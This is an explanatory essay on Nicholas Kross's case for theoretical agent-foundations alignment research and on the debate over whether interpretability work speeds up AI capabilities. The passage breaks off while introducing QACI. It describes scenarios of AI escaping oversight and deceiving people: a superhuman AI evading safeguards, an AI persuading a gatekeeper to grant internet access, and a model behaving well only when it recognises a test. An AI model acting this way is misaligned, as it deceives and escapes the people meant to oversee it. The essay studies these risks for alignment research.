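# Nicholas Kross's case for theoretical AI alignment research

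## What does Kross argue, and what is agent foundations?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most alignment researchers study current machine-learning systems and extend the methods used to train them, an approach called prosaic alignment. A much smaller group works on agent foundations, which is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and optimization are. This research is meant to help align AI far more capable than today's. Nicholas Kross, who also posts as Heather Kross, thinks agent foundations deserves more people and money than it gets.

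Kross has worked as a software engineer, has a bachelor's degree in computer science with a minor in mathematics, and does spare-time research on theoretical alignment. Kross also took part in SERI MATS, a training programme at Stanford and Berkeley for independent alignment researchers. Kross's posts are on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, where Kross posted regularly from October 2021 to January 2024. The case is spread across an agenda, a dialogue, some short essays and many comments. The closest to an overview is *My AI alignment research agenda and threat model right now*, from late May 2023.

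Kross's argument has three steps. First, observing a mind is not enough to steer it. Second, steering it requires a theory of what thoughts and goals are, which nobody has yet. Third, developing that theory requires mathematicians, and the field is not training them.

Kross is more confident in some of these steps than in others. The first is close to a truism, and Kross treats it as one. On the second, Kross thinks that even with excellent tools for reading a neural network, some theory is likely still necessary to tell whether a change to the network has constrained all of its behaviour or only one part. On the third, Kross (2024) offers "strong hunches, weakly held" in *Learning Math in Time for Alignment*, and claims only that technical alignment work takes a non-trivial amount of mathematics, which might be pure theory or might be closer to machine learning or biology. Kross considers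 it possible that alignment will take entirely new mathematics.

### Three questions about agents

*AI risk intro 2*, a plain-language introduction to the field, describes a spectrum that runs from highly theoretical mathematics and philosophy to experiments on the newest deep-learning models. Agent foundations is at the theoretical end. Its starting point is usually the textbook account of a rational agent, which picks the action

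$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w)$$

Here $w$ is a way the world might turn out, $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes action $a$, and $U(w)$ is how much the agent wants it. This works for a chess program, which is outside the board, but it causes problems when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about.

Take an agent with $n$ bits of memory. Its memory can be in $2^n$ different states. A world that contains this memory and a single further bit has $2^{n+1}$ states, so the agent cannot hold even a separate label for each, let alone a probability. Any real agent therefore has to model a world larger than itself, with hypotheses that are all somewhat wrong, and the formula gives no guidance on doing that well. One attempt at an answer is infra-Bayesianism, a theory that the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has developed with others. It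 replaces the single distribution $P$ with a set $C$ of distributions, and the agent picks the action whose worst case is best:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{P \in C} \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w)$$

An agent of this kind can be certain that every second digit of a sequence is zero and have no view about the digits in between. An ordinary Bayesian agent would have to invent probabilities for those digits.

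Another difficulty arises if the agent knows its own program. The formula compares all the available actions, including the ones the agent won't take. But an agent that can read its own code may be able to prove which action it will take, and then any statement that begins "if I took the other action" has a false premise. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a false premise. Researchers have built toy cases in which an agent choosing between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note takes the five because of a valid proof that taking the ten would be worse. Nobody thinks a sensible agent reasons like this, but it is hard to specify how it reasons instead.

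The third question, "What's the type signature of an agent?", is the closest to Kross's own agenda. In programming, a type signature specifies what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it returns. The textbook agent takes a history of observations and returns an action, but a thermostat also fits that description. The textbook definition also treats the agent's $U$ as given. A trained neural network is a very long list of numbers, none of them labelled "goal", so a developer who wants to know whether the network has the intended goal first needs an account of what having a goal would mean in terms of those numbers. Without one, the developer can only test behaviour, and a capable system might behave well in tests for the wrong reasons.

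Nate Soares of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the general case for this kind of work in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Soares considers the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI "quite dim" without some "science of artificial minds", but also expects such a science to make AI more powerful well before it makes alignment possible. Kross worries that interpretability (research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings) will do the same, but if Soares is right, that worry also applies to the theoretical work Kross supports.

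Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposing view in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He observes that progress in deep learning has been almost entirely empirical, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and expects alignment to go the same way. He is criticizing the mathematical work of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center rather than MIRI's, but the criticism applies to both. It is less clear how much this proves, because the hacks made systems perform well on tasks where people could see the result, while agent foundations researchers worry about systems whose results people can no longer judge.

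### MIRI, and who does the work now

Agent foundations began as the research programme of MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded under another name in 2000. MIRI's researchers set out the programme in a technical agenda at the end of 2014. They did not know which methods would produce the first very capable AI, so they looked for properties that any reliable agent would have, whatever its design. Few universities were interested. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

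In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments first halted the race to build more powerful systems. Their decision was based on the time available, so it doesn't show whether the research questions were the right ones. The agent foundations researchers left MIRI that year. One of them, Abram Demski, posted "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" on 8 August 2024.

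Kross had been unhappy with MIRI for a different reason. In *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, a dialogue with another forum member, Kross complains that MIRI worked slowly and almost entirely in-house for years, when it could have trained and funded other people to do the same kind of research. Then OpenAI and its rivals arrived, and most alignment money went to work that the big companies already wanted done. MIRI's exit in 2024 lends some support to the complaint, because once the institute changed its mind, its researchers had to look for money individually.

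The field survived in a scattered form. LessWrong's index page, *Agent Foundations*, shows a steady run of posts into 2026. Alex Altair runs the Dovetail fellowship, and in January 2026 he announced a coming round of talks by its fellows. Kosoy was offering mentorship that month, and Cole Wyeth works on idealized agents that learn by considering every computable hypothesis. A conference on agent foundations was held at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025, and the organizers announced another there for 2026. There is also some institutional hiring. Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent, offered Richard Ngo a staff post to do agent foundations research, according to *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. It later withdrew the offer because it feared that his public political opinions would put off other recruits. All of this is small compared with the alignment teams at the big AI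 companies, and much of it depends on a few people.

### Steering cognition and choosing values

Kross's agenda of May 2023 starts from the threat that someone builds an AI far smarter than any person or small group of people, and that it gets past any safeguards that don't change its goals. Kross relies on two standard ideas, that high intelligence can go with almost any goal and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather power and resources. Kross thought this could start within a year and a half (by the end of 2024) and would probably happen within ten years (by 2033), barring a nuclear war or some other catastrophe.

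To show what is missing, Kross imagines that a box arrives today at one of the leading AI groups. The group plugs in a USB drive containing its alignment solution, presses a button, and gets a superhuman AI that runs on that solution. The box expires in a week. Kross thought humanity would be unlikely to survive the week, whichever group got the box and however good its intentions, mainly because no group had an adequate answer ready for either of two subproblems.

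The first of these, which Kross calls steering cognition, is whether anyone can control how a powerful mind thinks and behaves at all. The second, choosing values, is what a steerable AI should aim at and how it gets that aim. Kross borrows an analogy from Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a 2018 dialogue about people who want to reach the moon before anyone has worked out the physics. Steering cognition corresponds to Newtonian mechanics, and choosing values to the flight plan.

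Kross regards interpretability, or insight into a network's workings, as essential to the first subproblem, because it is hard to get better at steering a boat if you can't tell where it is. But Kross also argues that better predictions don't by themselves give you control. If you are stuck in a self-driving car that is about to hit a wall, predicting the angle of impact more accurately won't turn the car. This second comparison assumes that the passenger has no working steering wheel, so how well it fits depends on how much control existing training methods already give. People who do prosaic alignment would say that they give a fair amount.

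The second subproblem covers both working out the right values and writing them into the machine. Kross treats these as one problem, reasoning that a superintelligent AI could probably do either job itself. The AI first needs a pointer, which is a description of where to find good values that is precise enough for it to follow with good results. Kross doesn't expect any unaided human to write out the full list of human values, because values are fragile, meaning that a powerful optimizer may sacrifice whatever the list leaves out. A mathematical abstraction of human values might work instead, with the AI filling in the details from observation. Kross puts three existing ideas under this heading: Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better; part of QACI, a scheme for defining an AI's goal mathematically; and moral uncertainty, the question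 of how to act when you don't know which moral view is right.

The two halves are less separate than the rocket analogy suggests. Kross wants to use a theory of abstraction from the independent researcher John Wentworth both to understand and change what is inside an artificial mind and to pin down what humans value. This explains much of Kross's emphasis on theory, since one result could help with both halves. If the theory fails, though, that would set back both.

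Solving the first half alone may not be an improvement, either. The agenda describes successful steering as limiting how badly things can go, but acknowledges that steering without good values could allow suffering on an enormous scale. Kross went further in a later forum reply. Kross then thought the most likely path to disaster would begin with somebody controlling an AI without having solved the second subproblem. Powerful people would use the AI to prop themselves up, and the world would get worse until the AI also became uncontrollable.

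### A hunch, and some hopeful signs

In a table in the agenda, Kross sorts AI and alignment organisations by how likely they are to cause a catastrophe and whether they care about the risk, but does not rank research approaches by promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all get "worrying", MIRI gets a "no", and Orthogonal, the nonprofit that Tamsin Leake founded to pursue QACI, gets a "kinda", although Kross was in close touch with people there. The list of planned work shows more clearly what Kross hopes for from research. It begins with finding mathematical structures that are actually useful for aligning smart systems, and it includes tracing a "thought" through a neural network from input to output. Such tracing is interpretability by any ordinary definition, so Kross can't be objecting to interpretability as such.

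One reason to expect useful structures to exist is a hunch Kross mentions in a comment on another writer's post. Several of the field's concepts, such as goals, boundaries and optimization, may each be isomorphic to one of a very few underlying mathematical objects. Two structures are isomorphic when their elements can be matched one to one in a way that preserves how the elements relate. For example, because $\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$, logarithms match the positive numbers under multiplication with the real numbers under addition, and anything proved about one structure can be translated into a result about the other. If goals and boundaries were related like that, a theorem about one would also give a theorem about the other, and a small field could learn about many concepts from a few results.

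This is only a hunch, and the comment gives no candidate objects. Under the forum question *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment*, one contributor lists the right mathematical language for modularity and boundaries among the open problems about agents. Another replies that the question is ill-posed because several frameworks will do, including quantum mechanics. They could both be right. If Kross's hunch is correct, the frameworks should turn out to be translations of one another, rather than descriptions of different things that are all called boundaries. Settling this would take definitions precise enough to compare, and producing them is a large part of the purpose of agent foundations.

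Kross was sometimes more hopeful about the field, and in May 2023 posted a list of "AI safety blessings". Kross wrote that a gradual rise in AI capabilities had come to seem more plausible, that members of the US Congress had seemed suitably scared at a hearing, and that China had issued rules on generative AI. The list also included progress by researchers "in obscure corners", naming Orthogonal, the company Conjecture, Wentworth and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks piece by piece.

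Kross's second list gave the worries: Elon Musk's new AI company, the scepticism of Yann LeCun at Meta, and the chance that any capable group with enough computing power causes a disaster by accident. Kross's hope depended on one to twenty unspecified people becoming very good at several things at once, including intelligence, conscientiousness and a security mindset. That is a surprisingly small number for someone who wants the field to recruit many mathematicians and physicists. Broad recruitment is consistent with needing so few people only if nobody can tell in advance who they will be.

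## Why does Kross think interpretability research can do harm?

Kross thinks interpretability is essential for steering a powerful mind, but that most work on it risks making things worse. Learning how a network works can help people build a stronger one, even if it gives them no better control. Kross makes this argument in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous* (2023), an essay for new researchers choosing a subfield, which Kross also entered in an AI risk essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

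Kross calls interpretability work dangerous when it makes an AI system more capable without making it more aligned with human goals. What decides this, Kross thinks, is whether the work gives people more control over the system, and the essay offers four rules of thumb for judging a project:

- It is dangerous if it gives a sharper picture of an AI's thinking but no reliable way to change that thinking.
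- It is less dangerous if people use it to make an AI they rely on safer, at the cost of some power or generality.
- It is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train.
- It is less dangerous if people use it as a steering mechanism, or together with one.

A commenter noticed that the rules don't quite match the definition. The definition weighs gains in capability against gains in alignment, but under the rule about training, any project that makes training easier counts as harmful, however much it also helps alignment. Kross conceded the point and explained that the basic idea is that most interpretability work makes powerful models more efficient to train or use. If that is true, the definition and the rules will usually agree. But a sceptical reader would want evidence for this claim, which the rules can't provide.

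### A network that learned to add

One of Kross's examples of interpretability research is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to do addition on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 100 + 50 is 37, because the count returns to zero after 112. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

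At first the network memorized its training examples and did badly on everything else. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump "grokking", and Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what caused it.

It turned out that the network was doing trigonometry. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It then combines the two inputs with a school identity,

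$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

and the matching one for the sine, where $x$ and $y$ are the angles for $a$ and $b$. Each possible answer $c$ gets a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens here only if $c$ is the right answer. With a single value of $k$ the best wrong answer would still get $\cos(2\pi/113)$, or about 0.998, which is uncomfortably close. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and their peaks coincide only at the right answer.

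Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they deleted everything in its output except the five frequencies, its error (measured by the usual training loss) fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five made the error much worse. They also found that the method formed between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while performance on new sums was still poor. The jump in performance came afterwards, as training removed the memorized answers.

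This is about as complete an explanation of a trained network as anyone has produced, but it is hard to generalize. Explaining one tiny network took a lot of manual work, and the researchers' measures of progress apply only to this task. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on a wider family of mathematical operations, describes the Fourier transforms central to the method as elegant but specific to modular addition.

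Kross doesn't apply the four rules to the study, and applying them gives no clear result. The study's picture of the network is extremely sharp, which counts against it unless the researchers can also change what they see. They can to some extent, because they know which parts to delete, but this only lets them break the addition or tidy it up. Nobody relies on the network, so weakening it makes no one safer. The finding that a general method can form during training long before it shows in tests might encourage a developer to persist with a model that looks stuck. That would improve capabilities only modestly, because Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when a jump would come. The study looks close to harmless by Kross's definition.

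### The sealed laboratory

The essay centers on a thought experiment that grew out of a question from a Discord user called "woog". In it, a laboratory does only interpretability research. Its staff can read everything published elsewhere, but nothing they learn may leave the building. The question is whether someone who works there is speeding up capabilities research.

Kross first divides the cases by what the laboratory studies. If it can train its own models at the scale of the best existing ones, it will probably advance capabilities. If it can only examine models that already exist, such as ChatGPT, it can't advance them by building something bigger. But Kross thinks it will still produce knowledge that would speed up capabilities work, either inside the laboratory or once it shares results with trusted partners. To be really safe it would have to avoid the newest models, which are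 also the ones most likely to be dangerous and deceptive. It could retreat to toy models, but Kross suspects that this would be useless because they are easy to interpret at a glance. (The adding network wasn't.)

Kross also divides the cases by what the laboratory releases. If it releases nothing, no developer can use its work to make an AI safer, and its donors have wasted their money. If it shares results with a few leading AI companies, Kross expects them to make their models more powerful without making them easier to steer, whatever their intentions. If it publishes its results, every other developer can do the same. The tools may also find only shallow problems, in which case developers may fix those, trust the model more, and leave any deeper problem in place.

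Kross's thought experiment assumes the main thing a reader might doubt, that developers will get more capability than control out of what they learn. If a laboratory trains no models and releases nothing, its knowledge can't reach anyone who would build a stronger AI with it, so the worst outcome is that the research is wasted. Kross gets harm out of this case only by letting the laboratory share its results, which contradicts the setup, or by imagining that it uses them to build something, which makes it a capabilities laboratory. In either case, the harm depends on the assumption about capability and control. Kross partly acknowledges this, since the passage begins by supposing that the rules of thumb apply to most interpretability research.

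Every branch of the argument also applies if the laboratory works on agent foundations instead. Kross needs a reason to think that theory has a better balance of benefit and harm, and the sealed laboratory example doesn't provide one.

The thought experiment does show how much depends on publication. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post on the same worry, concludes that the answer depends on how easily each result advances alignment compared with capabilities. It recommends that work with high potential to advance capabilities go to a restricted audience first. Kross allows that an organisation might avoid all the bad branches, but saw little evidence that the leading companies were trying, unless they had policies on hazardous information that Kross didn't know about. Anthropic did have such a policy. Christopher Olah, who works on interpretability there,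 had explained by March 2023 that the company treats no research area as automatically safe to publish, weighs each release separately, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviews are, so this answers only part of Kross's complaint.

Kross's case would be stronger with an example of interpretability producing a big jump in capabilities. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* offers Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, as one. DeepMind found a new pattern in how a model's size should grow with the available computing power, and used it to train Chinchilla, which beat its competitors. This shows that insight into language models can make them stronger. But it isn't much evidence about interpretability in particular, because that kind of insight comes from training models of many sizes and comparing their scores, which doesn't require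 examining their internal workings.

### Kross's check against the evidence

Kross then describes what we should expect to see if interpretability were safe. Rival schools of thought would exist about how networks think, and new results would count for or against them. Developers would adopt interpretability techniques in their most important models, even when this made the models less capable. Progress in capabilities would slow down, or at least not speed up because of interpretability.

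In May 2023 Kross found little of this. There were rival schools, but new results hardly seemed to affect them. Some techniques were used in training, but Kross knew of no finding from an interpretability tool that had led to a change of course or a deeper fix in a mainstream model. Capabilities were advancing quickly, which could mean that interpretability made no difference, that developers used it and still built models that were hard to control, or that it helped in ways outsiders couldn't see. Kross concluded that the work was often ignored or not very useful, which was "a far cry from it being fully-dangerous, at least at present".

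That is a much milder finding than the title suggests, and it is hard to reconcile with the end of the essay, where Kross predicts that the probability of catastrophe will tend to rise if alignment-minded researchers keep going into interpretability. If the work has had almost no effect, it can't have done much to speed up AI. It could still do harm by occupying people who would otherwise have worked on something better, and this is the part of Kross's case that the weak evidence doesn't undermine.

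### The replies under the post

One commenter didn't see why controlling a powerful mind should be impossible, since researchers who find a cluster of problematic neurons can remove it. But the commenter acknowledged that the network might then behave unpredictably, or grow the neurons back if its developers retrained it, and that repeated removal would select for bad clusters that escape detection. The commenter hoped that using several detection methods would leave only small clusters, too weak to do much damage.

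Another reader replied that removal has steeply diminishing returns. Someone could probably get a model trained to predict human chess games to play like the top tenth of the humans it learned from by adjusting a few important neurons, but no amount of adjustment will make it play like Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The reader expected the same for moral quality, and wanted researchers to define good behaviour and help an AI develop new abilities to pursue it. This is close to Kross's position, and it is a better argument than the sealed laboratory because it includes a mechanism.

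Someone else worried that if interpretability research succeeds, people could steer a language model towards any set of values, including bad ones, and mass-produce fake news with a consistent ideology. Kross largely agreed. In this reply, mentioned earlier, Kross called human misuse of a controlled AI the most likely first step towards disaster. Kross considered a permanent surveillance state, whose rulers stay in control of a fairly weak AI, a separate outcome that also matters.

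The last worry is that interpretability tools could help an AI persuade people by making its statements credible. Suppose an AI wants internet access and has to persuade a human gatekeeper. A gatekeeper who can't check the AI's statements may sensibly ignore them all, but good interpretability tools would let the AI prove that it is telling the truth. If the tools work, the AI can persuade the gatekeeper only with true statements, though these can still mislead. The risk is much worse if the tools are slightly wrong and the gatekeeper doesn't know it. The commenter was unsure whether such tools would ever be good enough to catch deception in very capable AI, but thought they had promising uses on weaker systems.

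### Serial and parallel research

Kross also thinks interpretability may do harm by attracting more money and people than more direct alignment research does, partly because the work is easier to divide among many researchers. Nate Soares gives the fullest account of why this might matter, in *A note about differential technological development*. In his example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If the AI is 26 years away and somebody's research brings it two years closer, nobody will finish the long pieces in time, even if that research completes all 900 parallel person-years.

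Soares's clearest example of parallel work is close to interpretability. With good enough tools, many researchers might work out what an artificial mind is thinking, though he doubts they will. His example of serial work is theory. He thinks technical fields often have to build on slightly wrong concepts for a generation before somebody finds better ones. He admits that theoretical work could advance capabilities too, but he feels much better about it. Still, he is too pessimistic about agent foundations to want everyone working on it.

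The numbers in Soares's example only partly support Kross's case. Four people can do all the serial work, one on each long piece. Sending another hundred researchers into interpretability does no harm as long as those four keep doing that work and AI doesn't arrive any sooner. So the example is a good argument for starting on theory early and for not shortening timelines, but a weaker one for moving many people into theory, unless nobody can tell in advance who the four will be.

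A reader of Soares's post asked him to quantify the effect of research on timelines, suspecting that other consequences, such as its influence on the attitudes of AI developers, often matter more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* challenges the assumption that AI research speeds up steadily with every doubling of the number of researchers, even when the researchers are AI. If that challenge is right, capabilities research has its own slow serial steps, and an interpretability result that shortened one of them would do far more harm than one that saved some labour.

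Even so, Soares is open to interpretability research. In a separate post, he writes that he would feel almost pure enthusiasm for a network of people, across organisations, who study modern AI systems and commit to keeping their insights from advancing capabilities. He expects the field may have to go private at some point, and mainly wants people to admit there is a trade-off.

### Segerie and Ngo

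Three months after Kross's essay, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected nearly all the reasons people give for expecting interpretability to help in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He disagreed that it would let researchers predict future systems or audit a model for deception. He thought people mostly used it to explain results after the fact, that conceptual advances were more urgent, and that using it successfully for safety could also help capabilities.

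This overlaps a good deal with Kross's view, but Segerie drew a different conclusion. In the comments on his post, he argued that too much effort was going into technical alignment of any kind while catastrophes from misuse or gross negligence might be close. He wanted more of that effort to go to governance and coordination, and said he would happily return to alignment once those dangers were under control.

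Ngo strongly disagreed with how Segerie reasoned about new science, because big breakthroughs open possibilities very hard to imagine beforehand. He called interpretability "our clear best bet" for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought most research on coordination was shallow. This is a serious problem for Kross, who also wants a principled understanding of minds and hopes to get it largely from mathematics. If Ngo is right, the theory may have to start from what people find inside networks. But Ngo's argument is about what the field might become, while Segerie's is about what it had delivered. A principled understanding of deep learning would also surely help people who want to build more powerful networks, so Ngo's optimism about interpretability gives Kross's fear some support.

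### Has a finding changed a mainstream model since?

The closest case is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic described suppressing internal features linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, so part of its good behaviour apparently depended on recognising the test. Interpretability thus changed what people could conclude from the safety tests of a mainstream model, which is more than Kross could find in 2023. Anthropic still released the model, so this was not quite a change of course.

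There are clearer corrections on a smaller scale. One network that guesses people's jobs from their biographies relied partly on gender. Researchers used interpretability to stop this, without needing labelled examples that separate gender from job. The startup Goodfire wants to use interpretability to guide training. A critic in the forum thread *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* observed that this seemed central to the company's marketing. Someone who knew the company's business then said that its techniques weren't being used to train the most advanced models, and the critic partly accepted this assurance.

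In August 2025, Christopher Potts wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's successes were increasing fast, but people working in it still met with scepticism or dismissal. Some of the largest hopes for the field have not yet been realised. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. He also expects better interpretability to help commercially, since companies keep AI out of high-stakes financial and safety-critical work partly because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. This is a hard case for Kross's definition, because the same tool would give people both more control over an AI and a reason to use it where a failure would do more damage.

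By 2026 people in the field were also arguing about what interpretability is for. Nanda, who led the study of the adding network, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. The team's "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" proposed giving up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks and measuring progress by results on safety problems. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that such work has to compete with methods that avoid the extra effort of looking inside the model. According to the post, the projects that survive will be those that improve measured results, whether or not they explain anything. The post casts particular doubt on new tools that put a network's internal activity into words, because these can hallucinate the thoughts that people are trying to monitor.

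The pragmatic approach aims at control, which counts in its favor under Kross's rules. But it gives up some of the understanding that Kross thinks people need in order to check how complete their control is. A tool that produces plausible but made-up descriptions of a network's thoughts would also give its users the false confidence Kross warned about in 2023.

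## Which theoretical research does Kross back, and can it be tested?

In the most direct argument for theory, Kross assumes that interpretability achieves nearly everything its supporters hope for. In this scenario, researchers could find the parts of a network that do its general reasoning and pursue its goals, and could overwrite those goals with better ones. Kross thinks this would solve most or all of the problem of steering cognition, but expects that researchers would still need some theory to tell whether the change governs the whole AI or only part of it.

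### Retargeting a search

Kross has in mind the method that Wentworth calls "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). A search is a process that takes a goal and looks for a plan to reach it. In a follow-up, *What’s General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth gives the example of planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle. A route planner accepts any start and destination, so you can retarget it by typing in another city. It can also call itself on smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

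Wentworth assumes that a powerful AI will develop a general search of this kind during training. He also assumes that it will form an internal concept of something people would want it to aim at, such as human values or what its user intends. Then there are three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of the chosen target.
2. Find its search process.
3. Rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

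Developers would probably have to compose the target in the AI's internal vocabulary and repeat the retargeting during training so that a misaligned AI never forms. If this worked, the AI would actually have the goal its developers picked. They would still have to pick a good one, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

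The route planner also illustrates Kross's worry. Suppose the engineers want the car to go to Denver instead, but they change the destination of the search that plans the leg to Sacramento. The car takes a different road and still ends up in Seattle. Wentworth wrote in the comments that developers should retarget only the "outermost call". Anyone can identify that call by reading a route planner's code, but for a neural network, someone first has to define "outermost" and then show that no other search has a goal of its own. The engineers can change a goal and watch what happens, but only in situations they think to test.

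This is a good argument for having some theory, but the theory may not have to come from agent foundations, because people might work out how trained networks are organized by experimenting on them. Kross allows for this, saying that the necessary mathematics might be closer to machine learning or biology.

### Natural abstraction

The assumption about concepts is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds learning about the same world will end up with many of the same high-level concepts, because the world makes those concepts useful. Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time even a superintelligence can't predict where each one will go. It can still use the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, so a human physicist and an alien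 would both have to settle on these quantities.

Wentworth has tried to make this precise with "natural latents". Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the molecules in two distant parts of the box, and let $\Lambda$ be the temperature. Then $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if, at least approximately,

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

The first line means that once you know the temperature, studying one part of the gas won't help you predict the other. The second line, where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty, means that you can work out the temperature from either part alone. A quantity that meets both conditions captures all the information the two parts share.

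Kross writes as if the hypothesis meant that the search modules exist. In Wentworth's version, it covers only the concepts, and the search is a separate assumption, so the plan can fail in two ways. If the hypothesis is false, an AI might predict people very well using internal quantities that match no human idea of what people value. Developers would then have nothing to connect the search to. Wentworth points out that interpretability could then fail entirely, along with other alignment plans that rely on it. If there is no general search, he suggests that the AI may not be very dangerous anyway, but this is reassuring only if an AI needs such a search to be dangerous.

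The hypothesis could also be true but not help much. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a system learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires, so even if it has a concept of the target, that concept may be very fuzzy. A reader of Wentworth's latest plan objected that ideas like love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI with a different kind of mind would have no particular reason to find them natural.

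### Does a trained AI contain a search?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind doubted this in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A model that can do $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence is in how it came up with those plans, and changing the test it applies at the end may not change much.

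Wentworth replied that good searches use shortcuts that work for many goals. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps wherever the start and exit are. Shah accepted that a trained AI could be built this way, though he still expected its abilities to be more specialized. Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish to argue for specialization. Its shortcuts are all about winning, so it would have to relearn most of those shortcuts if its goal were to collect as many pawns as possible.

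Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether someone with complete knowledge of a human brain could retarget a person. Shah thought this wasn't possible. Wentworth thought it basically was, since people take on all sorts of odd jobs and work out how to do them, but he expected the result to be quite unlike a normal human.

A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly account of his research, took this much further, asking whether a small brain edit could keep a clever person working on one hard problem in number theory while alone on an island for fifty years with plenty of supplies. The commenter argued that the person would sooner or later wonder why they were doing it, and that an edit that removed the ability to ask such questions would probably also remove the ability to do research. Another commenter found retargeting more plausible, because he can ask himself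 what he would do if he had different goals, and the plans he comes up with aren't much worse than his usual ones. The two roughly agreed about short tasks but disagreed about whether anything similar could hold for decades, and a superintelligence would have to keep its goal for much longer than that.

### Wentworth's reasons for starting with foundations

Wentworth gives his own argument for theory in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He bases it on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once somebody optimizes for it. In his example, planners reward a Soviet factory for the number of nails it makes, so it makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they reward it for weight instead, it makes a few big lumps. He expects the same kind of failure if people train a powerful AI to do what looks good to them.

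Wentworth thinks a precise enough definition can escape this. His example is an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Suppose its internal signal $X$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the leak is $Y = X^2$. The correlation between them is zero, which sounds safe. But an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows $X$ exactly. The right thing to measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

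which comes to about 0.92 bits here, out of the 1.58 bits in $X$. If the designers get this down to zero, no amount of cleverness will extract anything about $X$ from $Y$. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under this kind of pressure a "True Name", and he wants True Names for goals, optimization and human values. It's a nice example, but an easy one, because everyone agrees what it means for an eavesdropper to learn nothing. Wentworth himself adds that he wants the True Name of human values "insofar as such a thing exists".

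He also thinks theory must come before trial and error. In *The Plan* (2021) he writes that no reasonable amount of work on a glider's range will get anyone to the moon, and that people don't yet understand alignment well enough to know whether a change to an AI has brought them any closer. He gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022, and expected the field to have a workable general approach in about five years. Progress has been much slower than he hoped. Four years later he described natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as "wide open". Among other things, he still couldn't explain how the laws that relate high-level quantities, such as the gas laws, follow from the low-level details.

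### QACI

QACI, the proposal from Tamsin Leake's group Orthogonal, would mathematically define an AI's goal as whatever a particular person would recommend after enough thought. Nobody would then have to write out human values.

It starts with a real event. A person, say Alice, opens a file of random data, called the question, on her computer. A day later she saves a second file, called the answer, and the day between them is the interval. The contents of the original files hardly matter, except that the question has to be so long and random that it almost certainly occurs nowhere else. It can then identify one place and time in the universe.

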